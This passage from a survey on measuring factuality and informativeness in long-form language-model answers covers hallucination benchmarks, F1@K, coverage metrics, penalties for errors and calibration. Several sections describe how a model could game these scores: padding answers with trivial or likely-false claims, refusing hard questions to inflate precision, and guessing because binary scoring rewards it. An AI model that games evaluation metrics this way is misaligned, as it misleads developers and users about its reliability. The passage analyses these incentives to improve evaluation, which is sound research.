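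More capable models generally did better. Without web search, GPT-5's average rate was 71.8%, compared with 85.1% for its smallest version, GPT-5 nano. Extra reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude's rate was about 45% at every setting, although it cited more sources as its reasoning effort increased.

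### Errors that return in later turns

In law, research and medicine, the models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes because the input for each new answer includes them. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

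Some errors do carry over, but the low figures suggest that repeated references explain only part of the rise, at least for Claude. Follow-up questions may also be more specific, and so harder to answer from memory. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant an error in the first answer and compare later turns with those in an unaltered conversation. Zhao and colleagues did this within single biographies and found almost no effect on the following sentences, though a model can reuse a citation more easily than a wrong date of birth.

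In programming conversations, the rate fell in later turns. These conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up.

### How far to trust HalluHard's figures

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on the source for 93.5% of the claims and on the content for 92.5%. HalluHard's judge agreed with their joint verdicts on 97.0% of sources and 87.9% of content, while SAFE agreed on 94.0% and 81.8%. The six-point gap on content amounts to only seven or eight verdicts.

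Many disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected a reference to a physics paper because the answer gave its pages as 637–644 and the publisher's record gave 637–645. In another case, the judge rejected a citation of a court decision because it could not confirm the page numbers, but a human checker found that the citation was correct. This is another example of the missing-evidence problem, because the judge counted an unconfirmed citation as a wrong one. HalluHard treats blocked web pages differently, instructing the judge not to record a hallucination if a technical fault prevents it from reading the source.

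The judge's errors are too small to explain the gap between 60% and 30%, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two models that score a few points apart. The results include no models released after December 2025.

### When the evidence is new or changes

HalluHard's research papers and medical guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, so a checker can usually find them. Claims about current events are harder to check because reliable evidence may not exist yet.

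In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on claims it was fact-checking. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. A single recorded error can cover several models.

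Most of the errors were about pictures and videos. After a Ryanair passenger was nearly sucked out of a plane window, for example, most of the models described an AI-generated image of the window as real. All of these models gave correct answers once Full Fact had published its article. Other corrections were incomplete. One Gemini model and Grok stopped describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real, but two other Gemini models did not. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then made a new error by stating that he wasn't the mayor of New York.

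These results show that such errors happen, but not how often, because Full Fact doesn't report the total number of questions it asked. OpenAI and Google objected that the tests used developer access rather than the ordinary chatbots, and Google described the Gemini models as out of date. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks could already have been available, so the retest doesn't show what Gemini would have answered on the first day.

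NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favourable result. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, to ask chatbots and search engines 30 questions about false stories promoted by China, Iran and Russia. NPR found that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked them. Full Fact deliberately asked its first questions before its own fact checks existed, which may explain much of the difference.

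An automatic checker faces the same difficulty as the chatbots. Suppose an answer describes the fake Ryanair picture as real. On the first day, a search might return only posts that share the picture and news reports about the flight, and a checker could wrongly label the claim "supported" instead of "not enough evidence". Two days later, it would find the fact check and reject the claim. False pages can also mislead a checker. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. Its links led to fake news articles, so a checker that accepted any matching page would have passed the claim about King Charles.

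In other cases, the facts change. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including questions about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. However, some models gave outdated figures or rules as current, and some gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. An old web page would support an outdated claim, so the checker has to compare the page's date with the date of the answer.

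Evaluators should therefore record when the model answered and when the checker searched, and keep copies of the pages the checker used. They should use the best evidence available now about the facts on the day of the answer to judge whether it misled its reader, but only pages that existed at the time to judge whether the model handled the available evidence well. By the second standard, a model that couldn't confirm the Ryanair picture on the first day and said so did better than one that guessed correctly.

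## Measuring how informative an answer is

A model can raise its precision by leaving things out. The biography "Marie Curie was a scientist" has a precision of 100%. A detailed biography with 57 supported claims and three unsupported ones has a precision of 95%, but most readers would learn far more from it.

An accurate answer can also mislead by leaving things out. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Samarinas, Krubner et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about the health effects of coffee. An answer that covers only the benefits, such as improved alertness, could be accurate throughout without mentioning anxiety or poor sleep. An evaluator giving a yes-or-no label would probably still call this answer informative, because it contains plenty of relevant detail. Evaluators therefore either count the supported claims or compare the answer with a list of what it should contain.

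### F1@K

Wei and colleagues introduced a score called F1@K with LongFact. It needs no list of facts, only a number K, which is how many facts the evaluator assumes the reader wants. For an answer with S supported and N unsupported claims:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = the smaller of S/K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If an answer has no supported claims, its score is zero.

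Suppose answer A has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and answer B has 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones.

| | Precision | Recall, K = 64 | F1@64 | Recall, K = 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Answer B | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Answer A is much better for a reader who wants 64 facts, but a reader who wants ten can get them all from answer B without answer A's ten unsupported claims. Answer B scores higher for any K up to 12, and answer A scores higher for any larger K.

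When S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K)

Adding a claim therefore raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Answer A scores 0.70 at K = 64, so adding a claim with a 36% chance of being supported would raise its score on average. If the model added ten claims and only four were supported, precision would fall from 80% to 73%, but F1@64 would rise slightly, from 0.702 to 0.710. A model trained to maximise F1@K could therefore learn to include claims that are more likely to fail the check than to pass it. Once an answer has K supported claims, further claims can't increase recall, so they affect the score only through precision.

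### How evaluators choose K

Wei and colleagues reported LongFact results at K = 64, the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, and at K = 178, the largest number in any answer. Song and colleagues set K to a separate median for each set of prompts, using answers from 16 models. K was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 21 for questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" and 11 for prompts that ChatGPT users had shared.

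The two medians for LongFact differ by a factor of two, although both describe answers to the same kind of prompt. VeriScore extracts fewer and larger claims than SAFE, and the medians come from different models. A value of K is therefore meaningful only for the splitting method that produced it.

Using a median for K also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. If an evaluator adds several wordy models, K rises and the same short answers score lower. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used K = 20 for biographies, whereas Song and colleagues used 26. An answer with 15 supported and five unsupported claims scores 0.75 at K = 20 and 0.65 at K = 26. The 2026 paper compared five ways of training a model to be more factual and found that the choice of K affected the results more than any of the training methods did.

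In Song and colleagues' tests, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and had an average F1@K of 56.0%. The November version wrote about nine sentences and scored 43.5%, a drop they attribute to its shorter answers. F1@K alone can't show whether the later version was less able to supply correct facts or just wrote less. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours long answers, and that it is debatable whether readers should always prefer them.

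*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines K as the number of supported facts the user wants, and describes listing all the expected facts as infeasible for open-ended text. If K is set to the median number of facts in models' answers, it reflects how much models write rather than how much readers want. Without evidence about readers, an evaluator can report scores for several values of K and give the value at which the ranking changes.

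### True claims that tell the reader little

F1@K gives every supported claim the same credit, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues tested training methods including FactGRPO, which counts a claim as correct whenever evidence supports it. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies that their FactGRPO model wrote. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for all the methods that produced long answers. Under F1@K, supported but irrelevant claims also raise recall until the answer contains K supported claims.

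An evaluator can instead weigh each claim by how much it narrows down the possibilities, as *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes. "Alan Turing was born in London" rules out more people than "Alan Turing was born in England", so it carries more information. Information theory usually expresses this in bits:

information = log₂(1 / share of people the claim fits)

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* measures what fraction of an answer's information is kept when it is reworded. It adds up the information in the distinct claims of each version, then divides the reworded version's total by the original's. For example, if one in eight people in a database were born in England and one in 64 in London, the claim that someone was born in England would carry three bits, and the claim that they were born in London would carry six.

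Scoring a claim by how many people it rules out is close to TruthfulQA's definition of informativeness as a reduction in uncertainty. A claim that fits almost everyone gets almost no credit. However, the most specific fact isn't always the most useful. Turing's exact date of birth rules out more people than the fact that he was a mathematician, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why he is famous.

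### Coverage of subtopics

ICAT, Samarinas and colleagues' method, replaces K with a list of subtopics that the answer should address. It splits the answer into claims, discards the unsupported ones and matches the rest to the subtopics:

coverage = subtopics addressed by at least one supported claim / all subtopics on the list

The final score is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, and the evaluator can weight either more heavily. For the coffee question, the list might include alertness, sleep, anxiety and heart disease. An answer with ten true claims about alertness would cover one of these four subtopics.

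ICAT has three versions. ICAT-M uses subtopics written by people and documents that people have labelled by subtopic. For each claim, it finds a document that supports the claim and assigns that document's subtopics to it. ICAT-S uses the same subtopics but has a language model match the claims to them. In ICAT-A, a model also writes the subtopics, up to ten per question. The human-written subtopics came from the 2009 to 2012 rounds of the TREC Web Track, a series of search-engine tests.

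Samarinas and colleagues compared ICAT's coverage scores with human labels for 50 of the TREC queries. Three crowd workers read each answer and marked which of the human-written subtopics it covered. The workers agreed closely. The table gives the correlation between the workers' coverage scores and ICAT's. Llama 3.1 70B matched the claims in ICAT-S and ICAT-A.

| Version | Evidence from a fixed document collection | Evidence from a web search |
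|---|---|---|
| ICAT-M | 0.20 | not tested |
| ICAT-S | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| ICAT-A | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Samarinas and colleagues call the correlation with human judgement strong, but even a correlation of 0.53 means that ICAT-S accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the human scores. This may be enough for comparing averages over many answers, but it is too little for judging a single answer. When ICAT-S used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the matcher, its correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.29.

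The workers judged coverage of the TREC subtopics, while ICAT-A measured coverage of its own subtopics, which Samarinas and colleagues considered more thorough. The low figures for ICAT-A suggest that two plausible lists for the same question can produce almost unrelated scores, but they don't prove that ICAT-A's lists are bad.

ICAT measures breadth rather than depth, because one supported claim is enough to cover a subtopic. An answer with a single sentence on each subtopic gets the same coverage score as one that explains them all in detail.

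### Comparing the answer with source documents

A list of individual facts is more detailed than a list of subtopics. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, draw such a list from a set of background texts, which they assume contain all the key information. An answer's score is the share of the relevant facts in these texts that it contains. The paper compares three ways of finding which facts an answer covers and which it misses.

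The pairwise method has a language model split the answer and the background texts into single facts, and discard facts from the texts that are barely relevant to the question. The model then compares the facts in pairs to decide whether one implies the other. A fact from the texts counts as covered if a fact in the answer implies it, either directly or through a chain of other facts. This requires a lot of computation, since with 20 facts in the answer and 60 in the texts, the model has to judge 5,940 relations.

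The question-based method has the model write questions about the texts and the answer, and discard the irrelevant ones. The model then answers each remaining question several times, each time using only the evaluated answer or one of the texts, and compares the results. Suppose one question is why Paris kept the Eiffel Tower after its permit ran out. If one of the texts mentions the antenna but the evaluated answer doesn't, the method lists the antenna as missing. This method needs fewer comparisons because it only compares answers to the same question.

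The end-to-end method gives the model the user's question, the background texts and the answer in one prompt, with an instruction to list the facts the answer covers and those it misses.

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets in which the background texts contradict one another. Existing labels show which texts each response reflects, so they could work out what range of scores made sense. They tried each method with five language models. With its best model, the end-to-end method gave a score consistent with the labels 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the question-based method with its best model. The pairwise method did worse than both with every model.

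They also read the output for 50 responses. The lists of covered and missing facts were fully correct for 88% of the responses with the end-to-end method, 66% with the question-based method and 48% with the pairwise method. The end-to-end method, which is the simplest, did best, but its results varied more from one model to another. It also sometimes failed to match a fact in a long text with the same fact worded differently in the answer.

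These tests measure how well the methods detect missing facts, especially when an answer presents only one side of a disagreement, but not whether readers find high-scoring answers more informative. The scores also depend on the method. On 500 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method. Dejl and colleagues think the gap arose because the question-based method covered more facts. Both methods still ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last among the five models.

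Dejl and colleagues' methods don't account for the reliability of each background text, so an answer can get a lower score for correctly leaving out a false claim found in one of them. An evaluator who collects the texts with a web search should therefore check them before treating an omission as a fault.

### Weighting facts by importance

Some omissions matter more than others. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, retrieve documents about the question, have a language model extract facts from them and merge near-duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They subtract one from each rating and divide by four, which gives values from 0 to 1. The evaluator chooses the weights α and β:

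importance = α × relevance + β × salience

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts

The table applies this to the question of why Paris kept the Eiffel Tower, with invented ratings and α = β = 1.

| Reference fact | Relevance rating | Salience rating | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower had become valuable as an antenna. | 5 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
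| The permit let it stand for twenty years. | 2 | 3 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| It was built for the World's Fair of 1889. | 2 | 2 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | 1 | 2 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

Suppose one answer mentions only the antenna, and another mentions everything else. Without weights, the antenna answer has a recall of 25% and the other answer 75%. With weights, the antenna answer has a recall of 2/3.5, or 57%, and the other answer 43%. This reversal makes sense because only the antenna explains why the city kept the tower. But the reversal depends on how the evaluator combines the ratings, since the two answers would tie at 50% if only salience counted.

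Jafari and colleagues tested six models. Unweighted recall ranged from 3% to 11% for biographies, from 30% to 44% for LongFact prompts, and from 4% to 9% for LongForm, a set of prompts that a language model wrote from existing documents. They also ranked the facts by importance and found that models covered the few most important facts better than the full set.

They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This is true for biographies and LongForm, but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The precision figures are also surprisingly low. GPT-4o mini's biographies had a precision of 13%, whereas Min and colleagues' annotators found Wikipedia support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies of people from the same set. Most of the failed claims lacked supporting evidence rather than being contradicted, so the retrieved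 documents may have contained too little information.

The instructions for extracting facts may also have lowered recall, because the model had to choose facts that offered "new insights or something unusual about the topic", which a reasonable general answer might well leave out. Jafari and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements, so there is no direct evidence that their importance ratings match what readers consider important.

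### Tests with a complete list of facts

A set of facts gathered from documents can always be incomplete. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting the facts in the prompt. In its "full" tasks, the model must use every fact and add no others, so the evaluator can calculate recall exactly. In its "partial" tasks, such as summarising an article, the model may choose the relevant facts, and the evaluator measures only precision. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) similarly distinguishes coverage, which requires a text to include everything in the data, from informativeness, which depends on how much of the data the text conveys.

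None of the models that He and colleagues tested got more than 30% of its answers to the full tasks exactly right. An answer fails even if it only leaves out a fact, so the remaining 70% or more, which they describe as hallucinating, is not the share of answers with invented claims. Training raised the average F1 score of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, calculated from exact precision and recall, from 69.1% to 91.0%.

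*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used records of Formula 1 races instead. For each strategic decision, software derived a list of facts from the timing data, such as when a driver stopped for tyres, which tyres the team fitted and how much time the move gained. The models received the data and had to explain the decision. A language model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and software checked them against the list.

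The most precise models were often not the most complete. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, at 0.89, but its recall was only 0.46, and it came last when Santillana combined the two scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.84. The pattern also appeared in weather forecasts that models wrote from official records. In English, Grok 4.3 again had the highest precision, at 0.95, with a recall of 0.51, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.85.

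To test whether models left out facts because the prompt didn't ask for them, Santillana tried a prompt that told them to state every fact the data supported. The table shows recall in English with the ordinary prompt and this one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for every fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
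| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Average recall fell when the models were asked for every fact, and only two of the five improved. Santillana concludes that poor prompting does not explain the omissions. The results suggest that asking for every fact is an unreliable way to reduce omissions, but they are weak evidence that it makes answers less complete, because most of the fall came from Grok. Without Grok, the average would have fallen from about 0.55 to 0.52.

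A measurement fault could also produce a drop in recall like Grok's. Its precision stayed at 0.88 while its recall fell by two thirds, which could happen if the software recorded no claims for many of its answers. Santillana reports that failed extractions sometimes counted as zero coverage, and that they reversed a ranking until he scored the answers again. It is unclear whether this affected the comparison of prompts. An evaluator who finds unusually low recall should look for answers with no extracted claims before attributing it to the model.

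Santillana also trained small models on explanations written by software from the race data. A Llama model with one billion parameters reached a recall of 0.97 with an average of 5.6 claims per answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 8.2 claims per answer in English and had a recall of 0.73. A short answer can be nearly complete if it contains the right facts, but F1@K would not reflect this if K were set too high. However, the training explanations stated the same facts used in the evaluation, so the small model's score doesn't show that it could explain a race in any other way.

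The list is complete only for the kinds of facts the software looks for. One model was given data that mentioned a protected teammate without naming him, but it called him Verstappen and described his part in a title fight. It still scored perfect precision because the software did not check names or causes of this kind.

### Can a list of facts be neutral?

One objection to all these lists is that somebody has to decide what belongs on them. A tourist and a radio engineer could ask the same question about the Eiffel Tower and want different details. If a model replaces a fact on the list with an equally useful one that isn't, it loses recall even though its answer is no worse. The weak correlations for ICAT-A and the request for unusual facts in Jafari and colleagues' instructions suggest that this problem arises in practice.

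*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question has a list of things to look for in an answer, which can include single facts, sets in which every item is necessary, steps in a particular order, and "flexible lists" from which the answer may choose. Each entry belongs to one of three tiers: essential to a correct answer, valuable, or helpful background.

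Suppose the question is which dishes use a certain ingredient, and the list names seven. One essential check is whether the answer mentions at least two of them. Seven checks in the "valuable" tier, one for each listed dish, give extra credit if the answer names that dish. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the score. The checks for ordered steps could also catch an answer that puts true events in the wrong order, an error that scoring claims separately can miss.

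A model judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If m, p, o and c are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for a tier is:

tier score = (m + 0.5p − 2c) / (m + p + o + 2c)

An answer that meets three checks scores 0.75 if it omits the content of a fourth, but only 0.2 if it contradicts it, so a confident error lowers the score much more than an omission. The overall score weights the three tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, with 58.7%.

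Flexible lists are a good answer to the complaint that a model must guess which of several equally good facts the evaluator has in mind. The score still isn't fully neutral, because people choose the tiers and their weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and lists, and human annotators then checked and revised them. Samarinas and colleagues warn that a model may have an advantage when it or a similar model has written the list, so Gemini's first place on GAMUT would be more convincing if another developer's model had written the drafts. An evaluator still needs to measure precision, because a false claim that contradicts nothing on the list doesn't lower the score.

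Users can avoid relying on someone else's choice of facts by supplying their own, as in He and colleagues' tasks, but only if they already know what the answer should contain. F1@K weights all facts equally, so a trivial claim earns as much credit as the one that answers the question. Reporting precision alone isn't neutral either, because it gives omissions no weight.

The objection is more serious for some questions than for others. Most doctors would probably agree that an answer about a drug's risks should mention its most dangerous side effects. They would agree less about what belongs in an overview of the drug's history. For open questions like the second, an evaluator can ask two groups of people to write lists independently, then score every answer against both. If the models rank in the same order on both lists, the choice of list probably doesn't explain the result. If the order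 changes, the evaluator should report both rankings and describe the readers each list was written for.

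## Scoring refusals, hedges and stated confidence

A model that is unsure of a fact can assert it anyway, hedge it, give a probability, leave it out or refuse to answer. Evaluators need a rule for scoring each case, because a model trained or selected on their scores will tend to do whatever scores best.

### What precision and F1@K do with doubt

Suppose a model can make nine true claims about Marie Curie but isn't sure when she won the chemistry prize. The correct year is 1911. The table gives the scores for four possible answers, with K set to 10.

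| What the model does | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the year as 1911 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Gives the year as 1910 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Leaves out the year | 9 | 0 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Refuses to answer | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Giving the year can never raise the model's precision, because leaving it out already scores 100%. Giving the year raises the expected F1@10 if the model has more than about a 47% chance of being right. That threshold is half the F1@10 score for leaving the year out.

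FActScore leaves refusals out of the average because their precision is undefined, so a model can score higher by refusing difficult questions. A model with 90% precision on famous people and 50% on obscure ones averages 70% over equal numbers of each, but it would average 90% if it refused to write about anyone obscure. Evaluators who report precision should therefore also report how often each model refused. F1@K has the opposite problem because it gives a refusal zero, the same score as an answer in which every claim is false.

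Neither formula has a rule for "possibly in 1910" or "there is a 60% chance that it was 1910", so the score depends on how the evaluator splits the answer. If the splitter drops the hedge, the checker will reject the claim as though the model had asserted it. If the splitter discards hedged statements as unverifiable, the answer scores as though the model had left out the year. If the hedge stays in the claim, the checker has to decide whether evidence for 1911 contradicts "possibly in 1910", and no source is likely to confirm the 60% figure.

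An evaluator can at least check whether a hedge remains after a sentence is split into claims. *FACTWASH* (2026), which looks for AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, has a model label whether each sentence is hedged and whether it is attributed to a source. The model must also list the words behind its decision, and the software discards the reply if those words fail a check against the sentence. Running the same test on the original sentence and the extracted claim would show whether the splitter had removed the hedge.

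### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common scoring rules encourage models to guess. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it beats "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

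Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions such a reply could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

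Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it contributes to hallucination in current models.

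### Penalising false claims

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and penalise errors accordingly. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss questions with a single answer. They note that an evaluator could treat a biography with any falsehood as an error, but that it would be natural to take the number of errors into account. One way to do this is to apply the rule to each claim. If a claim has probability p of being true, then:

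average score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

At t = 0.75, a claim that the model holds with 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, provided the confidence is accurate. A claim held with 90% confidence is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should include the 90% claim and leave out the 60% one. At t = 0.5, the 60% claim would be worth 0.2, and the model should include it too.

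The next table shows the total scores of the two answers used earlier to illustrate F1@K, and of a refusal.

| Answer | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 supported claims, 10 unsupported | 30 | 10 | −50 |
| B: 10 supported claims, none unsupported | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer A is better than a refusal only when errors do little harm. The right penalty for errors depends on the use, since a made-up expansion of an acronym usually matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that the model can adjust how much it guesses. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model scores higher than one that guesses more may depend on which penalty the evaluator chose.

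An evaluator can also repeat the same prompts at several values of the threshold t. As t rises, a model that follows the rule should leave out more claims, and a smaller share of the claims it keeps should be false. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state probabilities. When the prompts for SimpleQA gave the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini. SimpleQA's answers are short, so this result doesn't show that a model can apply a threshold to each of fifty claims in a long answer.

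### What the penalty leaves out

The rule gives every true claim one point, so a model can raise its score by padding its answer. At t = 0.75, it can offset one false claim by adding three trivially true ones, such as "Warsaw is a place". Dividing the total by the number of claims doesn't solve this, because safe claims still raise the average of any answer that contains an error. It also makes the score for a refusal undefined again, since a refusal contains no claims.

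Weighting each claim by its importance would remove most of the credit for padding. But the penalty for an error should reflect the harm it could do, which may depend little on how informative the claim is. A wrong dose in a medical answer could deserve a far larger penalty than a wrong date in the drug's history. The rule also doesn't penalize omissions, so an evaluator still needs to measure recall.

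Penalties also magnify mistakes by the checker. If an answer makes 50 true claims and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of them, its precision falls from 100% to 95%, but its penalty score at t = 0.75 falls from 50 to 40 on average. Claims without enough evidence to settle them cause a larger version of the same problem. At the same t, an answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsettled ones scores 10 if the unsettled claims count as errors and 40 if they count as zero.

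### Whether a hedged false claim is false

The main reason not to count the date in "She won the chemistry prize, possibly in 1910" as a false claim is that the sentence does not assert that Curie won it in 1910. Not counting it also fits TruthfulQA's definition, under which answers that express doubt are truthful. Counting the hedged date as false would give it the same score as a flat assertion, so training on that score would not reward a model for warning its readers. Kalai and colleagues criticise binary scoring partly because it gives no credit for expressing doubt or leaving out dubious details.

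On the other hand, a reader may remember the date and forget the "possibly". Excusing hedged errors would also let a model put "possibly" before every date and never lose a point. Stating a probability doesn't always help either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, which they consider unnatural. The statement could be accurate, but the reader would learn nothing from it.

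The strict definition suggests that a hedged claim isn't false, but a score used for training also has to prevent models from abusing hedges. One compromise is to give hedged claims zero points whether they are true or false, the same as omitted claims. At t = 0.75, the model would then do best to assert the claims it holds with more than 75% confidence and hedge or omit the others. A model that hedged everything would score zero. The drawback is that a useful warning scores no better than leaving it out, so evaluators should also report how many claims were hedged and what share of them were true.

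If a claim comes with a probability, the evaluator can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. A false claim scores 0.36 if the model gave it a 60% chance and 0.81 if it gave it 90%. A true claim scores 0.16 at 60% and 0.01 at 90%. A model gets the best average by stating the probability it actually assigns to each claim, without exaggerating its confidence or doubt.

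### Calibration in long answers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For a long answer, this means that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Evaluators usually collect claims from many answers, group them by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of the claims) × |average confidence − share that is true|

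Suppose a model makes 60 claims with 90% confidence, of which 48 are true, and 40 claims with 60% confidence, of which 24 are true. The model is ten percentage points overconfident on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Words such as "probably" don't give a numerical confidence, but evaluators can group claims by the words used and calculate the share of each group that is true. If 80% of the "probably" claims and 40% of the "possibly" claims are true, readers can use the wording to judge which claims are more likely to be true. Models express doubt in many ways, so evaluators have to decide which expressions belong in the same group. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) has a language model merge expressions such as "possible" and "possibly",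 but keep "uncertain" separate from "not certain".

Calibration can also change within an answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks in which the correctness of each part of the answer is known in advance. When confidence was measured by average token probability, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of the answer to above 0.5 near the end. For methods that adjusted the confidence scores in bins, the error was high at first and much lower afterwards. A single ECE for whole answers would hide both changes.

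A well-calibrated model's confidence scores may not help readers tell true claims from false ones. If 72% of a model's claims are true and it gives each one 72% confidence, its ECE is zero, but every claim has the same score. Researchers measure how well the scores separate true claims from false ones with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

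### Comparing ways to estimate confidence

Most methods for estimating a model's confidence were designed for short answers and, according to *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), can't be applied directly to single claims in a long answer. Bouchard and colleagues compared several methods that can be applied to single claims and that use only the text models produce. They tested five models on 500 biographies and on 400 science and geography questions. Each model answered every question once, then ten more times to provide samples for comparison.

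The claim-response method checks whether the ten samples support each claim in the original answer. A smaller model estimates the probability that each sample implies the claim, and the average of these probabilities is the claim's confidence score. The idea is that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned and vary details it makes up.

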